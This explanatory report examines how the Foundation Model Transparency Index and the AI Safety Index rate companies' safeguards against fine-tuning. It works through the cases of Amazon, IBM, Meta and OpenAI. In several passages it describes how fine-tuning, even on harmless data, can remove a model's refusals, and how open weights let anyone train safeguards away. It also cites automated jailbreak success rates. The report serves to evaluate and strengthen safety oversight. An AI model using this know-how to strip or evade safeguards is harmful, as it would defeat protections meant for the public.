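# How AI transparency indices and safety scorecards rate safeguards on fine-tuning

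## Who rates AI companies, and what can protect a model when customers modify it?

Several organisations publish ratings of AI companies. They compare what each company has made public about its models and conduct with a fixed list of criteria, then award a score or letter grade. A few of the criteria concern fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. Businesses use fine-tuning to fit a general model to a particular job, but it can also weaken the earlier training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore needs fine-tuning safeguards, which are measures that stop the process from producing a harmful model or limit what people can do with one.

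### What fine-tuning does

The property company CoStar Group needed a model that could handle a very large number of home searches on Homes.com quickly and cheaply. According to Microsoft, CoStar chose Ministral-3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, and fine-tuned it on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Training data for a job like this might pair a shopper's request, such as three bedrooms near a school under a certain price, with the exact search it should produce. After training on enough of these pairs, the model produces such searches without long instructions. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists other common uses, including classification, nuanced translation and writing in a fixed format.

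A language model's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), often billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts them again, so it may also change the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fitting a model to a user's task or preferred style can compromise its safety, even when the user intends no harm. In the experiments in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026), guardrails weakened more when the customer's data closely resembled the original safety training data. Customers who have never seen the safety data can hardly avoid this overlap.

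### Developer, host and customer

The Homes.com job involved three companies. Mistral was the developer, the company that trained the original model. CoStar was the customer. Microsoft was the host, a company that runs or fine-tunes open-weight models for customers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters.

Other writers divide the field a little differently. Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, wrote the first version of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) for organisations that train models. A later, expanded version has separate entries for "hosting services", such as Hugging Face, and "model adapters", which include both people who tune a model for their own purposes and firms, such as Databricks, that support the tuning. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett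 and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model, from an individual to a large corporation, so CoStar would be the downstream developer in the Homes.com case.

A company can both develop a model and host it for fine-tuning. Microsoft has done both with Phi-4-mini-instruct, but it has also offered customers fine-tuning of Mistral-Large-2411, which it did not develop. A rating of Microsoft as a developer could therefore cover how it trained Phi and leave out what it does when a customer fine-tunes a Mistral model on its servers.

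### Two routes to a modified model

In hosted fine-tuning, a company trains the model on its own servers using examples the customer uploads, and the customer then sends requests to the tuned model. Because the company controls the servers, it can read the data, test the tuned model, and filter what passes between the model and its users.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and train them further on whatever data they like. The developer sees neither the data nor the new model's answers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine leading companies, core safety filters stay active during hosted tuning, but people who hold the weights can potentially disable every protection unless the developer has built in tamper-resistant controls. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards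 survive changes to its weights.

A developer can also attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. Partnership on AI considers such licences hard to enforce, because copies spread beyond the developer's control and usually only the rightsholder or its agent can pursue a breach.

Hosted fine-tuning is the more controllable route only if the company uses its controls. After testing two models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in a January 2024 policy brief that a closed model becomes "much closer" to an open one in risk once customers can fine-tune it over the internet. How far that applies to a service today depends on what the company does between the customer's upload of training data and the deployment of the tuned model.

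The Homes.com job falls between the two routes. Microsoft could apply any check it chose to CoStar's data and the tuned model, but someone who disliked the checks could download an open-weight model and tune it elsewhere.

### One fine-tuning job, step by step

A company can first check who the customer is, what the model is for, and whether the customer has broken the rules before. OpenAI has shown that a company can closely control who may fine-tune its models, although it did so to retire a product. Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to create jobs on May 7, 2026. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. A company could use the same controls to admit only customers it has vetted.

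A company can also choose which models to open for fine-tuning, since a weaker model can do less damage if its refusals fail. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic has allowed fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock service.

OpenAI requires at least ten training examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, so a training file can be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon, or to write with bad intent. Microsoft screens the file automatically on import. If the screening finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found, such as hate or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. This kind of screening works against a file full of abuse, but it won't flag a file of house searches, and harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

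Testing the finished model covers some of that gap, because it examines what the model now does, whatever the data looked like. Microsoft tests for harmful responses after training and before the customer can deploy the model. OpenAI has also run safety tests, and a thread on its developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes one customer's experience with them. The customer had tuned GPT-4.1 mini on questions about data, each paired with a plan for the analysis, and the tuned model failed. The customer then retried an older data set that had passed before, using the same settings, and that failed too. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, and rejected jobs might need a day or two before another attempt. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that such tests can block models, including some that should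 have passed.

After deployment, the company can run an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's answers before they reach the user. Fine-tuning changes the model but not the filter, so the filter can still catch harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, though it will miss some. The company can also monitor use over a longer period, looking for patterns of abuse across many requests or acting on complaints. Partnership on AI suggests that hosting services set up a regular process for receiving, reviewing and acting on reports of violations.

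As a last resort, the company can suspend access by closing the account or switching off the tuned model. That power is considerable as long as the model runs only on the company's servers. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, every customer's tuned version will stop working the same day.

Safeguards on a fine-tuned model depend largely on where its weights end up. Microsoft does not let customers download them from its serverless service. If a host does allow the download, some safeguards have already taken effect, but others stop working.

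| Step | Safeguard | After the customer downloads the tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Customer checks | They tell the host nothing about anyone to whom the customer passes the weights |
| Upload | Data screening | The customer can train the model further on data that nobody screens |
| End of training | Test of the tuned model | The result holds only for the version that the host tested |
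| Each answer | Output filter | It works only if the customer installs one |
| Use over time | Monitoring | The host no longer sees any requests |
| Response to abuse | Suspension | It blocks new jobs, while the downloaded copy keeps working |

The download matters more if the developer never released the model's weights, because it would give the customer weights they couldn't otherwise get. If the original was open-weight, the customer could have obtained it anyway, and the host provides the computing power and saves the customer the work of fine-tuning.

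### The ratings

The oldest rating discussed here is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which began at Stanford in 2023. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a single question or criterion. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

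The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, one of which concerns fine-tuning, and seven outside experts used the evidence to assign letter grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute also names two related efforts. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks and was last updated in September 2025. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies by their published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will look for and how it will respond. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests how the models themselves behave rather than what their makers promise. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker uses 17 benchmarks,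 according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The FMTI is a transparency index, which rates what companies disclose about their practices, regardless of how good those practices are. The AI Safety Index is a safety scorecard, which rates the quality of the practices, mostly from public evidence. A company that discloses in full detail that it does no testing could score well on a transparency index but should score badly on a safety scorecard.

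DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its leading models. One of Wan and colleagues' indicators is "Are the model's weights openly released?", which as worded counts publication in a developer's favour. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek's release in its evidence on fine-tuning with the remark "No tamper-resistant safeguards". Both entries are reasonable, because open weights let outsiders run and study a model without asking permission and also let anyone train its refusals away.

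The two kinds of rating overlap more than their definitions suggest, because a safety scorecard also relies on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A host that screened every fine-tuning job without disclosing it would look to an outside panel much like a host that screened none.

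## What does the Foundation Model Transparency Index ask about fine-tuning?

None of the FMTI's 100 indicators is about fine-tuning safeguards, but a company can mention them in answer to a broader question. Amazon did so in 2025, in one item of a list that earned it a point. How informative that point is depends on how the index team words its questions and how strictly it marks the answers.

### How an indicator works

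Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what a company must disclose, and an example of an answer that would earn the point. The definition of "Mitigations taxonomy" is "Are the post-training mitigations implemented when developing the model disclosed?" According to the notes, post-training mitigations are steps a developer takes late in training to make harm less likely or less severe, and the company must list all of them. In the sample answer, an imaginary developer lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with human feedback (training on people's judgements of the model's answers) and says it uses no other methods.

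Each answer earns one point or none, and all points count equally. A developer can also earn the point for listing its mitigations by reporting that it doesn't mitigate risk in this way. The same option exists for three neighbouring indicators, which cover the risk each mitigation addresses, how well the mitigations work, and whether outsiders can repeat the tests of them. In theory, a developer could earn all four points by reporting that it has no such mitigations. No company seems to have tried this in 2025, because none earned the point for repeatable tests.

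Wan and colleagues divide the 100 indicators by stage of a model's life. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into building a model, such as data, computing power and money. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself and its release, including its abilities, risks and mitigations. The 36 downstream indicators cover the model's use, including usage statistics and enforcement of the developer's rules. A fine-tuning safeguard could belong with the model indicators if the developer builds it into the weights, or with the downstream indicators if it is a check that runs on the developer's servers.

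Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the index team compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond before the scores became final, and this stage raised the average by almost ten points.

The stage matters because it draws out information that companies may not disclose until someone asks for it. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which publishes the index, includes each company's answers next to the scores. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* shows that Amazon at first disclosed nothing about the stages in which it released its model. Amazon then added that it had run a private beta for four to five weeks with internal and external customers, and it received the point.

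The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on a single flagship model, which leaves out much fine-tuning. OpenAI's flagship was o3, but the forum customer whose tuned model failed a safety test had started from GPT-4.1 mini. Anthropic's was Claude 4, but the model it opened to fine-tuning is Claude 3 Haiku. Mistral's was Mistral Medium 3, but CoStar fine-tuned Ministral-3B for its home searches. All three companies could report fully and honestly on their flagships without covering these other models.

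### Fine-tuning in the definitions and notes

The word "fine-tuning" appears in the notes or sample answers for six of the 100 indicators, but in none of the definitions. It mostly refers to a step in the developer's own training. For example, one sample answer lists "domain-specific fine-tuning" as the fourth of five stages in building a model, before a final round of safety training.

The exception is "Model dependencies", which covers whether a developer built its model from an existing one. The notes list fine-tuning as one way to do this, along with merging models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The sample answer describes a model as a fine-tuned version of an invented "Camel-70B". One organisation may fine-tune another's model, as in the Homes.com case, but to earn the point, the organisation that did the tuning only has to name its starting model and its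 method. It doesn't have to say what the original developer did to protect that model.

Seven companies earned this point. Amazon didn't, because it answered that its Nova models "are not disclosed to be derived from other models". Amazon would have earned the point by stating plainly that they were not derived from any other model.

Several of the last 16 indicators concern customers who build on a model. Their definitions mention "downstream developers" and "enterprise users" but don't distinguish customers who write instructions for the model from those who retrain it.

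*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the original 100 indicators, which the team used again in 2024. They were also divided into three parts, with 32 upstream, 33 model and 35 downstream indicators, but only nine remain unchanged in the 2025 list. In the original indicators too, fine-tuning comes up as part of the developer's own work. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, mentions fine-tuning details among the data disclosures that the first edition required. The indicator on data size did not require a breakdown by training phase. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), IBM earned that point by disclosing a single figure, 2.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

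The 2025 edition dropped the original indicators on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and allows appeals. It replaced them with indicators on how often a company enforces its policy and how the policy varies by region, which made the index slightly less relevant to fine-tuning customers. The OpenAI customer whose older data set suddenly failed a safety test would have cared more about an explanation and a right of appeal, although it is debatable whether failing that test counts as enforcement.

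The revised list was still current at the end of July 2026, when the index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), listed the December 2025 edition as the latest.

### The nearest indicators

To earn the point for "Specialized access", a company must disclose whether it gives selected users something the public doesn't get, such as early access, subsidised access or unreleased weights, and the number of such users in academia, industry, non-profits and government. A fine-tuning service might count as specialized access if it is limited to a few vetted customers, but probably not if it is open to anyone who pays. Either way, the company could earn the point without mentioning any checks on the training data.

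Amazon earned the point by answering that it provides no specialized access to its Nova models, although the same report mentions fine-tuning by customers. The scorers accepted both answers, so they probably don't regard fine-tuning as specialized access. But they may have been lenient, since they gave Amazon the point despite its private beta with external customers, which looks a lot like early access.

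A developer earns the "Open weights" point if it lets the public download its flagship model's weights for free, even if it openly restricts who may have them. Five companies earned it. People can fine-tune such a model without its developer seeing, but the indicator doesn't measure how much training it would take to remove the model's refusals, so a developer earns the same point whether or not it has worked on tamper resistance.

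"External developer mitigations" covers protections against adversarial attacks that a company builds in or recommends for the businesses that use its model. An adversarial attack is usually an input crafted to make a model misbehave. A shop with a customer-service chatbot might want a filter to stop strangers from tricking the bot into abusive replies. The company would earn the point for offering that filter, which would also catch some harmful answers from a fine-tuned model. The definition doesn't cover data screening, which protects other people in case the shop itself uploads harmful training data.

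The definition of "Enterprise mitigations" is looser. It covers "additional or specialized mitigations for enterprise users", so a host could reasonably include its screening and testing of fine-tuning jobs, or it could describe only protections unrelated to training. "Documentation for responsible use" has the same weakness. A good guide would warn downstream developers that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and explain how to test for this. But the definition doesn't require that warning, so a guide without it could pass.

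These three indicators belong to a group of five on downstream mitigations. Companies averaged 75% on this group, the highest average among the major groups that Wan and colleagues compare. Seven of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, earned all five points. With so many companies tied at full marks, these scores would do little to help a customer choose between fine-tuning services, even if every answer had covered fine-tuning.

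Two indicators cover how a company enforces its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with a model. One covers the company's methods, which for a host might include vetting customers, monitoring their use and closing accounts. The other covers enforcement statistics. A total number of closed accounts would be useful, but it would combine people who misused an ordinary chatbot with people who trained a harmful model, and it would not show whether the host had ever rejected a training file.

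For "Misuse incident reporting protocol", a company must explain how to report misuse, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it will publish the results. The notes give cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns as examples of misuse. A campaign run with a fine-tuned model would fall under such a protocol, but the company wouldn't have to disclose whether the model had been fine-tuned. Without that detail, outsiders couldn't tell whether a fine-tuning safeguard had failed.

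### Amazon's report

Amazon is a useful test because it trains its own Nova models and hosts them on Bedrock alongside models from other developers. The index scored Amazon on Nova Premier and gave it 39 points out of 100, close to the average.

Amazon describes its fine-tuning safeguards in its answer on mitigations. They are the fourth of seven kinds of mitigation it lists, and are meant to "make models resilient against malicious customer fine-tuning" that could undo the original safety training. These results from Stanford CRFM show how far the scorers checked that claim.

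| Indicator | Amazon's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigations taxonomy | Seven kinds of mitigation, including fine-tuning safeguards | 1 |
| Mitigations taxonomy mapped to risk taxonomy | Links its safety training and its input and output filters to risks, but not its fine-tuning safeguards | 1 |
| Mitigations efficacy | Nothing disclosed | 0 |
| External reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Nothing disclosed | 0 |
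| Safe harbor | No disclosed policy on legal action against good-faith researchers | 0 |
| Misuse incident reporting protocol | A form for reporting abuse, but no protocol | 0 |

Amazon doesn't say in this answer what the safeguards are. "Resilient" suggests that Amazon trains the model so that later training can't easily remove its refusals, which would be a form of tamper resistance. It could equally mean that Amazon screens the customer's file or tests the finished model. Amazon also doesn't specify at which step of a fine-tuning job the safeguards operate, or whether they work on every Nova model.

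The description also covers only malicious fine-tuning, although customers can weaken a model's safety unintentionally too. Amazon may also protect against this, but it didn't have to address it to earn the point.

The second point in the table is harder to justify. The notes require a company to give a complete account of the main risk that each mitigation addresses. Amazon did this for its safety training and its runtime filters, but it named no risk for its fine-tuning safeguards, its checks on its own training data or its watermarks. The scorers still found that Amazon had "clearly mapped" its mitigations to risks. Under a stricter reading, Amazon would have lost the point or, better, explained which risks its fine-tuning safeguards address.

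The efficacy indicator doesn't measure how well safeguards on fine-tuning work. A company earns the point by publishing results from risk tests run before and after it applies its mitigations. In the sample answer, attacks designed to draw out help with cybercrime succeed 56% of the time before the mitigations and 10% afterwards. These figures are invented, and they describe a model that no customer has fine-tuned yet. To evaluate a fine-tuning safeguard, Amazon would have to run the same harmful fine-tuning job with and without the safeguard, then test both resulting models. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI all earned the efficacy point without needing to run such an experiment.

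The obvious way for an outside researcher to check Amazon's claim would be to pay for a fine-tuning job with harmful data and see what happens. But Amazon's policy forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters", and the company has not disclosed whether it would take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith. Amazon does run a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to report flaws and covers models on Bedrock. Participants must agree not to share their findings with any third party, so a researcher who found a hole in the fine-tuning safeguards this way could tell only Amazon. Amazon still earned the points for both its bug bounty and its disclosure process.

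In its answers on data and usage, Amazon says that Bedrock doesn't store or log customers' prompts or the model's answers, and that the Nova developers receive no usage data from Bedrock. This is good for customers' privacy, but it may also limit long-term monitoring of a fine-tuned model, since patterns of abuse are hard to spot without records. Amazon could still run automatic checks as requests pass through. It received one point for being clear about which services provide it with usage data. An explanation of how it monitors the other services would belong under the indicator on enforcement methods, but that indicator's definition doesn't mention fine-tuned models.

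The report also describes customers training models, under the heading of benefits. Amazon says customers can use Nova Premier as a "teacher" to train a smaller model, such as Nova Pro, for a particular job. One Nova Pro model trained this way was 20% more accurate at calling other software than the original. The scorers gave no point because they wanted evidence of real-world benefits. Neither the question nor Amazon's answer covered whether the smaller model still refused the requests it had refused before this training.

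### What IBM's 95 covers

IBM earned 95 of 100 points for Granite 3.3, an open-weight model. It got all 34 upstream points, 28 of the 30 model points and 33 of the 36 downstream points. It missed two points that no company earned, one for disclosing the overlap between training and test data and one for letting outsiders repeat its tests of mitigations. The other three points it missed were in the groups on usage data, impact and acceptable use.

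IBM's score shows that it answered nearly every question about Granite. No indicator requires a company to report whether its model's refusals would withstand a few hours of fine-tuning by an outsider, so the score can't be used to judge whether Granite's would. IBM also earned all five points for downstream mitigations, which can help a business use Granite safely, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can ignore them.

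Some of IBM's disclosures would nonetheless help an outsider test how fine-tuning changes Granite's risks. Wan and colleagues report that IBM was the only company to release the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation. Because the weights are also public, a researcher could run IBM's tests on Granite, fine-tune it, and run them again. Nobody outside Amazon could do the same with Nova Premier, since Amazon has released neither the weights nor the code and prompts for its risk tests. IBM was also the only company to release its training code, which makes both this experiment and harmful fine-tuning easier.

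The data indicators could also help customers. If guardrails weaken most when a customer's data resembles the original safety training data, customers need to know what that data looked like. IBM earned the point for "Data replicability", which requires a developer to list all the training data that is public or available from third parties and explain where to find it. A customer could compare a fine-tuning file with any safety data on those lists. The comparison might be incomplete, because Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records that IBM used models to generate new training data, which the lists need not include. It would still be more than most developers allow, as eight of the 13 companies earned no points for describing the properties of their data.

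An index that doesn't mention fine-tuning safeguards can therefore reward disclosures that help people study them, but readers have to check the individual answers to find those disclosures. IBM earned the point for its repeatable risk tests and missed the one for disclosing the overlap between training and test data. Its total would be the same if those two results were reversed.

### Does the index suit services better than models?

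*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert et al., 2023) argues that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI published the critique on its blog in October 2023, the month the index's first edition appeared, and later revised it. The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model the index had scored, or belonged to institutions involved in the project.

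The critics distinguish between a model and a hosted service. Researchers make a model once, document it and release it under a licence. A company that runs a service has a continuing relationship with its customers and can monitor what they do, change the terms or close an account. According to the critics, the index team wrote its questions for services but also applied them to released models. They counted more than ten questions that made no sense for BLOOM-Z, including some about market sectors and the number of people affected. Developers who give away a model can't easily know these things, and secretly tracking its users would be worse than not knowing.

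This criticism is largely right about fine-tuning. A developer that has released its model's weights can't screen the data other people train on or suspend their copies, so the indicators on enforcement and misuse have little to do with fine-tuning of downloaded weights, the route that most needs attention. The developer could still report how it tested the model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning before release. An indicator asking for this would suit open-weight developers well, but neither the index team nor its critics proposed one.

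The criticism doesn't excuse every low score. DeepSeek earned none of the five points for downstream mitigations and none of the seven for monitoring after release. It publishes weights, but it also runs a consumer app and sells access to its flagship model through its own servers, so most of those questions applied to part of its business. Despite the supposed bias, the five open-weight developers in the 2025 edition outscored the eight others on average in all three groups of indicators, including the downstream one.

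The index's team replied that it does reward the release of weights. In a message that EleutherAI quotes, the team named six indicators on which a developer with open weights scores points. EleutherAI found that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are not public, had earned five of the six. On that count, releasing the weights was worth one point in 100, so a developer gains very little in the index by giving up control over fine-tuning.

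The authors also told the critics that a developer could earn points on user data by disclosing that it doesn't store or sell any. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for not denying things they obviously weren't doing. The 2025 edition partly addresses this objection. On several indicators, a developer can now earn the point by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it.

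The critics also complained that companies could raise their scores by assigning staff to write documents, whatever their actual practices. Amazon's fine-tuning safeguards are a fair example, since the scorers accepted a short description with no detail. Points are harder to earn where the index requires results. Eight companies earned the point for listing their mitigations, three for showing how well the mitigations work, and none for letting outsiders repeat the tests. An indicator that required test results from a fine-tuned model would probably be just as hard to satisfy with written descriptions alone.

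## How does the AI Safety Index score protection against fine-tuning?

The AI Safety Index has an indicator named "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning". Most of the evidence under it is about who can fine-tune a company's models, and very little is about what fine-tuning does to the safeguards. Reviewers read the evidence for this indicator and eight others, then give each company a single grade for all nine, so the indicator has no score of its own.

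### The definition and the reasons for it

In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute uses this indicator to evaluate whether companies maintain safeguards that stop fine-tuning from removing a model's built-in safety measures. The institute separates evidence on "supervised or hosted fine-tuning", where it assumes the company's core filters remain active, from evidence on full releases of a model's weights, where only tamper-resistant controls could protect the safeguards.

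The institute reasons that releasing weights may let malicious people remove or override a model's safety mechanisms and create uncensored or harmful versions of it. It says supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, "preserves core safety guardrails while enabling responsible customization".

That last claim is doubtful as worded. "Supervised" refers to a training method in which the model learns from example answers, not to oversight of the customer. A person who has downloaded a model can do supervised fine-tuning with no filter. Hosted fine-tuning also isn't always supervised. OpenAI's service for its o4-mini model, which the institute lists as evidence, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers. The institute presumably means fine-tuning on a company's servers, whatever the method.

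The definition covers only filters, a modest claim that is probably true of most large services. According to the rationale, guardrails in general survive fine-tuning, including the model's own refusals, which is a much stronger claim.

In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute claimed only that supervised fine-tuning "helps maintain" guardrails, and it cited three research papers. One was *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. The two later editions use the more confident wording and cite no research under this indicator.

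### When a company publishes nothing

Under the same definition, if a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or weight release for its frontier systems (its most advanced models), the institute assumes that the public can neither fine-tune nor download them. In the FMTI, by contrast, a company that discloses nothing on an indicator usually loses the point.

The rule makes sense for weights. A release is public, so if nobody can find the files, the developer almost certainly hasn't released them. The rule also makes sense for a fine-tuning service open to anyone who pays, because the company has to advertise it.

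Private fine-tuning arrangements are harder to score. Suppose a company fine-tunes its flagship model for a few large customers under contract, never screens their data, and doesn't disclose the service. The institute would treat that model as closed to fine-tuning. If a competitor publicly described the same service, the institute would include it in the evidence and reviewers could see that the competitor didn't screen the data, so the competitor would look worse despite being more open.

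### The evidence on nine companies

Reviewers received this evidence for the July 2026 edition. The institute first listed Z.ai, a Chinese developer, as Zhipu AI. Alibaba Cloud develops the Qwen models.

| Company | Flagship and its weights | Other open-weight models | Hosted fine-tuning | Remark on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, protected | None listed | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock | Mitigations in place for hosted fine-tuning |
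| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, protected | gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, closing down | Open models support custom safety policies |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, protected | Gemma, most recently Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and three Gemini 2.5 models | Mitigations in place for hosted fine-tuning |
| Meta | Muse Spark, protected | Llama, most recently Llama 4 Maverick | None listed | No tamper resistance |
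| xAI | Grok 4.2, protected | Grok 1 | None listed | No tamper resistance |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max, protected | Qwen family, including the 3.5 and 3.6 series | None listed | No tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | V4, open | None listed | None listed | No tamper resistance |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, open | None listed | None listed | No tamper resistance |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, open | None listed | None listed | No tamper resistance |

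Six of the nine companies keep their flagship model's weights private, but all except Anthropic have released the weights of at least one model. "Protected" therefore describes only a company's flagship, and the open models below it vary a lot. xAI released Grok 1 in 2024, while Alibaba Cloud's open Qwen 3.6 series has a higher version number than the flagship that the institute rated. The institute describes both as non-frontier and makes the same remark about their tamper resistance, although a harmful version of Qwen 3.6 could presumably do more damage.

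Only three companies have an entry for hosted fine-tuning. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the only description of the safeguards is "Safety mitigations are in place." That could describe a company that screens every training file, tests every tuned model and monitors how customers use it, or one that runs a single basic output filter. Amazon's claim in its FMTI report was also vague, but it named the threat as malicious fine-tuning by customers.

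The entries list the models that people can fine-tune or download, but none contains a test result. This is odd, because the indicator belongs to a domain called Current Harms, which the institute says covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". The institute could have looked for an experiment in which someone fine-tuned a model on harmful data through a company's service and then measured how often the tuned model refused dangerous requests.

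The July 2025 edition put the fine-tuning indicator in a group called "Robustness", beside two sets of results from attacks on models. For one set, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used automated jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's refusals) on 50 harmful prompts. The attacks succeeded every time against DeepSeek's R1 and 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. The fine-tuning indicator had no comparable figures. By December 2025 the institute had moved it to a group called "Digital Responsibility", with watermarking and user privacy. The new group suits the indicator's evidence better, since all three indicators mainly describe what companies offer.

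### Changes since the first edition

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, in December 2024. A panel of seven experts graded six companies, which *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024) lists as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic came first with a C, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The index has included the fine-tuning indicator since at least the second edition, in July 2025. That edition added DeepSeek to the companies graded, and later editions added Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. The institute aims to publish twice a year, and in late August its page for the previous edition still listed the July 2026 edition as the latest.

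Several entries have hardly changed. Anthropic's has been the same in all three editions since July 2025, with a protected flagship and hosted fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, and xAI's has also stayed the same. DeepSeek and Z.ai have released the weights of each new flagship.

Google has expanded its fine-tuning service. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed one Google model that customers could fine-tune, Gemini 2.0 Flash. By December it listed five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flagship it rated. That is the only case in these three editions where a company's hosted fine-tuning service covered its rated flagship. Customers could still fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2026, but Google had a newer flagship by then, so Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as one of its lesser models.

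The index has dropped some remarks about safeguards without explanation. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning, which then covered GPT-4o and o4-mini, had safety mitigations in place. The next two editions omit that sentence and list the GPT-4.1 models instead of GPT-4o. OpenAI probably hadn't dropped its safeguards, because a customer's fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini failed a safety test. More likely, the institute's staff left the sentence out when they rewrote the entry.

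In December 2025 the institute also noted that neither OpenAI's gpt-oss models nor Google's Gemma had tamper-resistant safeguards. The July 2026 edition omits this remark for both companies but keeps it for the six others that have released weights. Nothing in the evidence suggests that OpenAI or Google had added any tamper resistance. The new comment that OpenAI's open models "support custom safety policies" isn't evidence of it, because a person who wants a harmful model can choose not to use such a policy. A reviewer who compared the nine entries could easily think that gpt-oss and Gemma were harder to tamper with than Llama or Qwen.

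### Meta keeps its flagship's weights

Meta's entry has changed more than any other. In both 2025 editions its flagship was Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download and which had no tamper-resistant safeguards. In July 2026 its flagship was Muse Spark, whose weights Meta has not released, so the institute now describes Meta's frontier weights as protected.

In July 2025, the index's reviewers criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for releasing weights, because malicious people could then remove the models' protections through fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, advised Meta to invest much more in safety research, especially on tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models. In December it advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. Meta has now withheld its best model, but the index's evidence still includes no tamper-resistant safeguard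 for Llama, and Meta can't recall the copies of Llama 4 Maverick already downloaded.

Withholding weights is a safeguard because outsiders can't retrain a model they can't obtain. Under the user privacy indicator in the same domain, however, the institute gives companies credit for letting customers obtain the flagship's weights and run the model privately. A hospital could then use the model without sending patients' records to the developer. The July 2025 panel credited Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for this while criticising all three for the risk from fine-tuning. A reviewer who cared equally about both might decide that releasing a flagship's weights shouldn't raise or lower a company's grade.

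Meta's grade for Current Harms fell from D+ to D- after the change. In their published comments, the reviewers cited problems with children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding against the company, and incidents with sexual companion chatbots. Muse Spark also had no results on any of the domain's four sets of safety benchmarks. Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth overall, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its grades had improved in four other domains, including information sharing, which rose from D- to D+.

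### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI's entry will change again soon because the company is closing its fine-tuning platform. The platform offers supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. New customers had already lost access by June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. It noted that existing customers could keep creating fine-tuning jobs until OpenAI retired the underlying models.

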